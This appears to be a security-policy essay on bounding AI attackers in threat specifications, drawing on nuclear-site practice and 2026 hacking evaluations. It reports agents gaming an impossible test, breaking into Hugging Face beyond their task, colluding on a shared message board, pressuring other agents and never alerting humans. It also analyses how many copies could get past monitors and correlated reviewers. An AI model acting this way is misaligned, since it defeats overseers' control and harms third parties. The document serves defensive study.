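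Some earlier work treated the gap as roughly this kind of fixed quantity. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, given FrontierMath's hardest problems in 2025, solved six in each of two runs but eight different problems across the two. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* then combined dozens of runs by GPT-5 and other models to estimate how much of the wider test they could solve between them with unlimited attempts. This estimate of below 70 percent was meant as an upper bound, but it covered only the models and harnesses of that time.

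AISI now recommends measuring a model's score at many budgets and plotting the curve, instead of reporting one score plus a correction. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound, and designers can extrapolate from the curve. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 points. If the trend continued to 500 million tokens, the success rate would be about 48 percent.

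A straight line of this kind assumes that each tenfold increase in budget adds the same amount, so it may slightly overestimate the model, which is safer than underestimating it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but at larger budgets each tenfold increase tended to add less than the one before.

Extrapolating from smaller token budgets works only if the budget is the main thing that changes and the model has begun to succeed at those budgets. A model that needs at least 30 million tokens to finish an attack will score zero at 5, 10 and 20 million, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. AISI lists how to estimate the results of larger runs from smaller ones as an open question.

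Harness changes are harder to allow for. Astra's gain from the second ARC-AGI-3 harness ranged from 36 to 81 points depending on its reasoning effort, so no single margin would fit even one model on one test. A margin based on older models may also be too small, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer ones usually gained more from large budgets. Near a test's ceiling, the margin can become too large to help a designer decide how many guards to hire or how closely to monitor a server. A designer who used the top of METR's widest interval for Sol, for example, would have to plan for an attacker able to do five years of work unaided.

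An operator can reduce the problem by freezing the harness and setting a hard limit on tokens. Testers can then use the same harness with a higher limit. The margin has to cover only what they missed under those conditions, as long as the AI can't get around the limit or run somewhere else.

### Why the same problem is smaller for human attackers

Test conditions affect people as well. METR's human testers are skilled professionals, but they lack the background knowledge a regular employee would have for each task, and METR thinks this probably makes them slower. Officials who judge an armed group by a training video or a failed attack could likewise be seeing it perform below its ability.

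Still, people can use most of their ability in any test. A burglar who can't open a lock in ten minutes might manage it in an hour, but test conditions can't make him forget what he has already tried each time he moves the pick. The ARC-AGI-3 harness had a similar effect on Sol. People also can't work 20 times as long on a problem for an extra $10, and they need sleep, pay and somewhere to hide. None of the 2026 studies tested people under the same changes of conditions as the models, so how much smaller the gap is for humans is a matter of judgement.

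AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks grew sevenfold when it changed one setting. An error that large is alarming in a threat specification, but testers can at least look for it before an attack by changing the conditions and running the test again. American nuclear planners, by contrast, learned how far they had underestimated human attackers only after a disaster.

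## How much can an AI's abilities grow after the specification is written?

Even a perfect test measures an AI's abilities only on the day of the test, but a site's defences have to work until the next review, which the IAEA suggests might come 12 to 18 months later. In that time the AI can become more capable while the specification stays the same. Its operator can give the same weights better software, more computing power or more access. The developer can replace the model with a later version, sometimes under the same name, or a new generation of model can take over the job and its permissions.

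In 2026, new model versions and generations made some test results out of date within months. There is less evidence about how much a model's abilities can grow while its weights stay the same.

### When the weights stay the same

An operator might raise its AI's token budget after officials have settled the specification, perhaps only because computing has become cheaper. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and its results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so the same weights would probably have got further with a larger budget. The Decoder points out that GPT-4o levelled off early on the same test, while the newest models kept improving steeply beyond 1 million tokens.

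A new scaffold sometimes makes only a small difference. When METR (2026) changed its testing software, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old version on the original tasks, which METR considers reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. But on the new set of tasks, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same time horizons with both versions. Because METR was replacing one general setup with another, this is weak evidence about a scaffold designed for a particular attack.

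Memory may matter more. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply when the harness preserved its reasoning from earlier in the same game. An AI that kept permanent notes could carry lessons from one job to the next for months. It might record which alarms the staff ignore, or where an administrator keeps passwords. A copy that testers ran in a fresh environment would have none of these notes, so its score would show little about how much they help.

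A model can also learn during one long task. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no way in built on purpose. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, achieved the goal of obtaining an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to log in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools.

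AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, and by the end the model had tools and knowledge of the network that it had lacked at the start. Freezing the weights and the scaffold would not prevent this kind of growth, though an operator could limit it by ending sessions early and erasing what the AI had made.

Extra access can also strengthen an attacker. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network, which should show how much the extra access helped. The mistake arguably made the simulation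 a more realistic test of an adversarial AI, because an AI that works for a site usually starts inside the network. Staff may also give it more access as they come to rely on it.

### When the developer releases a later version

In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If both versions had the same true success rate, the newer one would still do this much better by chance in roughly one comparison in five.

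AISI also found that the newer version could complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, whereas the first version had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office-computing parts.

| Simulated network | Model | Date of AISI's report | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
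| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | All 12 |

OpenAI's models have improved as quickly. On the company's hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. A specification based on the August score would have badly understated the attacker's abilities by November.

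A later version can also become more dangerous without passing any new tests, by working faster and at lower cost. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the median run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and its cost from $429 to $168, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

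Speed matters because defenders have to respond before an attack is finished, just as guards at a nuclear plant have to arrive before the attackers get through the last door. If a company's staff checked their systems thoroughly once a day, they would probably interrupt an attack that takes 42 hours, but one that takes 15 hours could be over before they looked. Some of the difference in speed may come from the computers that ran the models, since METR notes that running times vary greatly with the hosting company and the agent's setup.

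### When a new generation takes over the role

Operators often replace an AI model the way they update other software, so the new model gets the old one's accounts, permissions and duties. The specification may look unchanged because the number of instances and their access are the same, but the model's skill has changed, and that may be the only entry nobody has checked.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. METR was testing Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI released Astra in September. A site that installed Sol in June and switched to Astra three months later would have replaced an AI that apparently couldn't break into this kind of network with one that reliably could. The next scheduled review might have been nine months or more away.

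OpenAI's own ratings also changed between the models. It rated Sol as High and both Astra models as Critical, which is one level higher. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. AISI considers that the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

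AISI's hacking exercises show how much can change over a full review cycle. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, the first version of Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time. A test of the best available model in March 2025 would have given a score of zero, and with a 12-month review interval, that score would have stayed in use until just before AISI published the 73 percent result.

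Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network. It had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had turned off some Windows defences that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, which was sensible for a threat specification because designers can't fully rely on an adversarial AI's safeguards to stop it.

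According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result was not proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

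### How much growth fits between two reviews?

Time horizons, the most common measure of this growth, have lengthened roughly exponentially. If a time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. If it doubles every four months, for example, it grows eightfold in a year. The table applies this formula to the published estimates.

| Doubling time | Whose estimate, and for what | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
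|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, hacking tasks, as of November 2025 | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 196 days | METR, mainly software tasks, since 2019 | 3.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, hacking tasks, late 2024 to February 2026 | 5.9 times | 14 times |
| 131 days | METR, mainly software tasks, since 2023 | 6.9 times | 18 times |
| 4 months | AISI's reading of METR's data since late 2024, including Mythos Preview | 8 times | 23 times |
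| 89 days | METR, mainly software tasks, since 2024 | 17 times | 71 times |

Over 18 months, the estimates range from 5 times to 71 times, so an official could justify very different descriptions of the attacker depending on which row they chose. The 89-day figure comes from the shortest of METR's three periods and is probably the least reliable. AISI's figure of 4.7 months is fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they had started a faster trend.

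METR's estimates also depend on which tasks it uses. When it revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The revision made progress since 2023 look about 20 percent faster.

Even so, the slowest estimate in the table implies that time horizons nearly triple between annual reviews. A description with room for fourfold growth would last 16 months if horizons double every 8 months, but only 8 months if they double every 4. Officials also need time to write a new description. The Department of Energy took 21 months to do so after September 2001, long enough for time horizons to grow 38-fold if they double every 4 months.

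### What does a longer time horizon mean for an attack?

The damage an attacker can do doesn't rise in proportion to the length of task it can complete, so an AI with a time horizon eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous.

Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 20 hours, which is AISI's estimate for The Last Ones. An AI with a 50 percent time horizon of 2.5 hours would almost certainly fail. If its horizon grew eightfold, to 20 hours, it would succeed about half the time. A second eightfold increase, to 160 hours, could only raise its success rate from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. The same growth factor can make a harmless AI dangerous or make little difference, depending on the AI's initial time horizon.

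Even that example assumes that the attack resembles the test tasks, which METR describes as cleaner than most real work. The test tasks have precise instructions and results that a computer can grade, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR's figures are also averages over tasks that are very easy or very hard for individual models. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if a model can usually complete tasks as long as a given attack, the attack might include a step that the model always gets wrong.

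METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. But it found similar exponential growth in other fields, so the growth rate may apply to an attacker's skills even if the horizon itself does not.

### Evidence for steadier or narrower growth

Some evidence suggests that progress has not accelerated recently. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its September 2026 analysis, the best score had risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. This steady rise is still compatible with rapid doubling of time horizons, because each extra point might correspond to a constant percentage increase in the length of task a model can complete.

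The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, better test scores don't always lead to better results in messy real work, and a serious attack may be more like that work than a test. Zero Energy is some evidence against this, since the Astra models had to do original research to get in, but it was a simulation with one clear goal.

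Growth may also be limited to certain skills. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a forum essay, argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. Simulations would not solve this, partly because automated researchers can't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand. The argument is weaker for hacking, because a model can practise on ordinary software and usually see at once whether an attack worked. But a model can't rehearse thousands of times for a task such as deceiving the guards at a particular site, so the argument is stronger there.

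The security company Irregular found this kind of uneven growth when it tested Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 percent for Sol to 100 percent for Astra, and the rate in simulated network attacks rose from 94 to 100 percent. The improvement may be larger than these figures show, because the tests can't measure anything above 100 percent. That limit can't explain the lack of progress at evasion, where Sol scored 51 percent and Astra 52 percent.

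Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's results, because the two organisations built different targets, which may have been hardened to different degrees. If the pattern holds, designers could expect monitoring to stay useful longer than defences that depend on the attacker not finding a flaw. They would have to estimate growth separately for each skill, in some cases from very little data.

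### Can forecasting supply the bound?

Officials could try to forecast the AI's abilities at the end of the review period and design for those, but such forecasts have a poor recent record. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a test network it had spent five months building. The Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

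CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"* reports that AISI repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026 and that progress still exceeded them. AISI's estimate of the doubling time had already fallen from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Someone who used the November figure to plan 18 months ahead would have allowed for growth of 4.8 times, about a third of what the February figure implies.

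Other forecasters have erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially, judging by recent test results. Officials can correct for a consistent error, but AISI's experience in 2026 suggests that forecasters can raise their estimates several times and still set them too low. A correction could also be too large if growth slows, for instance because developers can't keep increasing what they spend on training.

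To set an upper bound, officials would need to know where growth stops, which is harder than forecasting the trend. Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first. METR has seen no sign of growth in time horizons slowing, and it warns that when researchers fit an S-shaped curve to only the early part, small differences in the data can produce very different final levels. Officials can therefore learn almost nothing from the current figures about the highest level an AI might reach.

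A forecast can still give a range. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which implies that time horizons would grow by a factor of 11 to 35 over 18 months. Officials could plan for the higher figure and accept some risk that it is too low. But the interval reflects only variation in METR's tasks and test runs, and the forecast assumes that the trend continues. Officials would also need a starting figure to multiply by the growth factor, and METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

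AISI described its latest measurement, the Zero Energy results, as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), and said the models could probably do more than it had reported. An official who forecast from those results would be multiplying a lower bound by an uncertain growth rate. The forecast could be a reasonable basis for planning, but calling it an upper bound would be misleading.

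### How human attackers improve

Armed groups also learn from experience and acquire new technology, but they have usually done so more slowly. The number of attackers that American nuclear plants had to plan for changed little between the 1970s and September 2001, when there were about six times that many hijackers. AISI estimates that AI time horizons for hacking double every 4.7 months, which is also about a sixfold increase in one year. Numbers of people and lengths of tasks aren't really comparable, but the difference in timescale is large.

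Human groups also tend to leave more traces as they grow. A developer can replace an AI model overnight, and outsiders may see only the same product name. An operator that runs the model on its own servers can record each new version, but may find it harder to notice that an AI has gradually collected useful notes or worked out a new technique halfway through a long task.

Human attackers may also become harder to describe, because they can use AI models. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations. A criminal group that switches to a newer model gains skill without recruiting or training anyone.

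In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports. In December, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. By that standard, a threat description written in December 2025 would be out of date before a review 18 months later, even if it covered only human attackers.

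## What changes when the attackers are many copies of one model?

Descriptions of human threats assume few attackers, such as the three attackers and one passive insider of the 1990s, because it is hard to recruit people who will keep a secret. If each recruit has a 10 percent chance of informing on the others, a group of 10 has about a 35 percent chance of keeping its secret, and a group of 50 has about a 0.5 percent chance. Real plotters choose people they trust, so 10 percent may be too high, but a larger group still has more people who could reveal the plot. The calculation also assumes that each recruit decides independently. Copies of one model might all decide the same way, and starting another copy takes only computing time.

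### Why nuclear sites want an insider to need an accomplice

According to the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (Nuclear Security Series No. 8-G, Rev. 1), insiders have at least one advantage over outsiders in access, authority or knowledge. Collusion is cooperation with another insider or an outsider for an illegal or malicious purpose.

Two of the guide's main protections work by forcing an insider to find an accomplice, though the guide doesn't call collusion rare. The first is compartmentalisation. Operators divide up areas, duties, working hours and information so that one insider is unlikely to have enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a malicious act. The second is the two-person rule, under which people can enter the most sensitive areas only in pairs. Each must clearly see the other and the nuclear material, and be trained well enough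 to recognise when something is wrong.

The IAEA warns that the two-person rule stops working if the pair become complacent, for instance through long friendship, and advises managers to rotate the pairs. Rotation helps because a dishonest employee can't count on the next partner being dishonest too. If both members of the pair are instances of the same model, replacing one with a new instance changes much less. The new instance hasn't read the same messages, which helps if those messages caused the problem, but it shares any flaw in the model's weights.

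The guide also says that it is challenging for operators to write enough collusion scenarios, because insiders with different access, authority and knowledge can combine in so many ways. A site with 100 employees has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. The guide suggests that operators instead evaluate the measures that make collusion harder. With copies of one model, a cautious designer could skip the combinations and treat all the instances as a single insider who holds every permission that any of them has. Ten instances that each had a different tenth of the access would then be treated as one insider with full access, and the designer would assume that compartmentalisation between them gave no protection.

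That is probably too pessimistic for most models today, since copies still need a way to work together. How easily they find one matters a lot, but until 2026 people mostly had to argue about it in theory.

### How many copies could there be?

In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of the argument that AI systems could overpower people through numbers, even if they were no cleverer. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

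We can estimate a figure like that with round numbers. Suppose training takes 10^30 basic operations, and a working copy uses 10^14 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. The amount of computing used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computing, the number would fall to about 300,000.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much computing power each copy uses, and recent models use a lot. Many of the best results in hacking tests came from letting one model use tens of millions of tokens, so an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between more copies and more capable ones. But even 300,000 copies would be far more attackers than any nuclear threat description includes.

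Running many copies of a model is already much cheaper than employing as many people. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168. At that price, 1,200 runs would cost about $200,000, and every copy would start with the same skills. A human group of that size would spend far more on wages alone and would have to train each member separately.

Copies may also already be inside the organisation they attack. A company that uses AI agents to write its software might give hundreds of instances access to its code, and a flaw in training could affect all of them. If the company misjudges the model's trustworthiness, the mistake applies to every copy, whereas a mistake about a human employee is usually limited to that employee because the company vets people individually.

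### What happened on OpenAI's message board

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a hacking test. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the messages the agents had sent one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

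Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, ExploitGym, intending to keep each one isolated. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into in the way the test requires, though they didn't intend this. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed that the internal system they all used to install software showed traces of other agents, and that they could leave messages there.

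One agent posted a request for help on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this.

The agents soon divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of an agent whose budget was running out, and became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent around 10 percent of all the assignments on the board. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents also set up personal mailboxes, rules for pausing or vetoing an action, and eventually digital signatures to prove who had sent a message.

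Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and asked them, sometimes with considerable pressure, to run experiments that would probably end their runs. The IAEA's guide expects insiders it categorizes as nonviolent to stop if they are likely to be identified. An employee has a job and possibly their freedom to lose, but an agent whose run is about to end has much less at stake, so the threat of being caught may not deter it.

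The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this shared effort to cheat. Before dawn on 11 July, one agent found a way to read data it wasn't supposed to see, and hundreds of others switched to the attack over the following hours. By the afternoon, about 60 percent of the traffic on the board concerned Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run, though they note that confirming this would take further experiments.

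The incident leaves an official with several figures that could go in the row for numbers.

| Group | Size |
|---|---|
| Agents launched on the test | Tens of thousands |
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | About 700 |
| Agents that the investigators found refusing outright | 1 |
| Agents that the investigators found alerting a human | None |

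Before the event, OpenAI could have known only the first of these figures. Most capability evaluations test a single agent, and such a test would have suggested one attacker.

Removing the message board stopped the cooperation only briefly. Agents had been using the same shared system to communicate in June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage that led to a security investigation. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system on 6 July, which erased the messages. Within about two days, new agents with no record of the old board had built two more, because the agent that started the main one didn't know that others had begun communicating about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented mailboxes separately. The agents shared a situation as well as weights, so neither case proves that identical weights were the cause, but both suggest that copies can arrive at the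 same plan without communicating.

### How far the July incident can be generalised

The timing of the attack suggests that few copies can be relied on to refuse. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when it began, over 90 percent quickly joined in. About 500 of the 1,200 agents stayed out, but at most about 50 of them were established on the board at the start, so most of the 500 had probably finished, arrived too late or been inactive. The investigators describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it.

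Many of those who joined also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A human plot is more likely to leak when many of the people involved have doubts. Here the agents seldom acted on their doubts, and they seem to have taken the others' behaviour as a reason to go along.

An AI search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. If each of about 1,300 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of trying, the chance that none would try was about one in 500,000. So either the chance per agent was much lower than 1 percent or the agents' decisions were strongly linked. Some agents noted that they had no obvious way to reach anyone, and nobody knows whether an easy reporting channel would have changed the result.

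The agents had a narrow motive, which was to pass an impossible test. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the program that would score their work, and 21 reasoned about helping other agents. They rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. Their motive is enough to make them adversarial, but it doesn't show that 700 copies would join a plan to sabotage a power plant. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful.

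Being copies may not be the only reason the agents cooperated. One OpenAI researcher said that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators didn't pursue this. About 5 percent of the agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they worked alongside the rest, which were instances of an internal research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to Sol and as the main driver of the incident.

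A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could repeat the hacking test with a model never trained to collaborate, with a mix of different companies' models, and with an obvious way to report problems. If cooperation dropped sharply without the collaboration training, that training would be the likely cause, and developers might be able to remove it. If models from different companies still cooperated, designers couldn't assume that mixing models would prevent cooperation.

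OpenAI was running the models under reduced safeguards to measure their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is encouraging for customers' systems, but those guardrails weren't protecting anyone in the research environment where the agents were running. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article about the technical report, puts the start of the behaviour more than two months before the break-in. If hundreds of human attackers had discussed their plans openly for two months, that would normally help the police a great deal, but such discussion only helps if somebody is reading the messages.

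### When one copy checks another

Companies increasingly use one AI instance to check another's work, for example by reviewing its code for hidden flaws. To be safer, a company might have two instances review each change, but the second adds less if it tends to miss the same flaws as the first.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 1 percent of planted flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same flaw 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01). If their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the failure rate of each.

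| Correlation between the reviewers' mistakes | Both miss the flaw | Missed by both, out of 100,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 505 |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely as it would be if the reviewers were independent. The second reviewer catches 99 percent of flaws overall, but it catches only about half of those the first one misses when the correlation is 0.5, and none of them when it is 1.

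More reviewers may not help either. Suppose each reviewer misses 1 percent of flaws, half because the model can't recognise that type of flaw and half through random slips. Two copies will both miss about 0.5 percent of flaws, and so will a hundred, because they all have the same blind spot. A hundred human reviewers would probably do better, since they trained in different places and worry about different things.

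The investigation of the July incident had a similar problem. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though Sol was one of the models they were investigating. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and the first Sol reviewer failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol reviewer to look again, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

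The investigators found no sign that Sol was deliberately covering for the other agents, but they couldn't rule it out. Whether reviewers miss the same flaws deliberately or by accident matters to a designer, because only accidental correlation is easy to measure. A company can plant 10,000 flaws and count how many get past both reviewers. It should expect about one if their mistakes are independent and about 50 if the correlation is 0.5. Colluding copies could do well in this test and still let something through later, as a sandbagging model might. A reviewer based on a different model might reduce both problems, but Sol and the research model cooperated, so this isn't guaranteed.

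### A small chance, tried a hundred times

Having many copies also helps an attacker, even if the copies never communicate. As the earlier calculation showed, a model that fails 100 trials in a row could still have a success rate of about 3 percent. The attacker needs only one success, so a rate that looks tolerable for one copy can make success very likely across many. If 100 copies each make one independent attempt at that rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent.

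In this case correlation can help the defender. If all 100 copies try the same method, and it works either for all of them or for none, they have the same 3 percent chance of success as one copy. If they split into ten groups that each try a different method, the chance that at least one group succeeds is about 26 percent. Copies that share a message board can raise their odds, because they can see what others have tried and choose something else.

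Repeated attempts can also give an attacker away. The IAEA tells operators evaluating the gradual theft of nuclear material to account for the chance of detection increasing each time a thief repeats the same action. The same reasoning applies to an AI that attacks one step at a time. If each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of triggering a full shutdown, the AI has at most about a 23 percent chance of succeeding before the shutdown, however many attempts it plans.

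That protection disappears if all 100 copies act at once, because their attempts are over before anyone can respond to the first alarm. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds goes back to 95 percent. To do the same, a human group would need 100 trained people in position at the same moment, and they would be hard to hide. An operator that already runs 100 agents may see nothing unusual until they act.

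### What keeps the numbers down

Computing power is the firmest limit. A thousand copies slow down or stop if the machines running them are full. Whoever controls the machines decides how much computing power each user gets. When the investigators used Sol for their analysis, for example, OpenAI first let them process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. An adversarial AI on its operator's servers would face similar limits unless it could change them or obtain computing power elsewhere. Several proposals for limiting the number of copies therefore start with the hardware.

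Some work also can't be divided among copies. If an attack takes 20 hours and half of that time goes to steps that must be done in order, it will take at least 10 hours no matter how many copies work on it. The agents in July got around part of this problem by exploring many routes at once, but the rest still couldn't get into Hugging Face until one agent found a way in.

Copies don't all behave alike, either, because each works from its own instructions and history. During the July attack, one agent found that it could send email from a hacked account and asked the board whether it should contact the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first one dropped it. Agents with small budgets took risks that agents with large budgets resisted. So a designer can't assume that the other copies would refuse or comply just because one did.

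The agents often coordinated poorly. They duplicated one another's work, accidentally impersonated one another and made confident predictions from very little data. One announced a risky step and waited about 40 seconds for objections before taking it. The main directory became so full of messages that some agents invented mailboxes. These problems are common in large organisations, and the agents had only a few days to solve them, so later groups may well do better.

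Nearly all the agents made the same mistake, and it was their biggest. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers that the test wanted. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected, and by 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to do it. A group of people with different backgrounds might have included someone who tried submitting an answer anyway.

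The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. They included all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Something outside the agents' control probably ended their runs, but the investigators don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

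## In what ways is an AI easier to bound than a human attacker?

The three people who investigated the July attack had about 1,300 transcripts of the attackers' reasoning and actions. Police investigating a terrorist plot are lucky to recover a few phones and find a witness who will talk. A developer can also test its model before any attack, as often as it likes and in conditions it chooses, which no intelligence service can do with an armed group. This testing should make some parts of a threat description easier to bound for an AI than for people.

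### What a developer can do with a model

Developers can test an AI on the same task many times, which removes much of the luck from an estimate of its abilities. Officials may see an armed group attempt only one raid, and can't easily tell whether it succeeded through skill or because a guard was asleep. If a model attempts a task 50 times and succeeds in 44 percent of the runs, its true success rate on that task is probably within about 14 percentage points of that figure.

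Developers can also save a model's state and restart from it. Suppose an AI agent declines to copy a password file, and its developer wonders whether it had noticed a monitoring program. The developer can go back to the moment before the decision and run the agent forward 200 times with every mention of the monitor removed, then 200 times with the mentions left in. Nothing else differs, so a large gap in how often the agent copies the file must come from the mentions of the monitor. Analysts who study terrorists have to compare different people in different places and guess which difference mattered.

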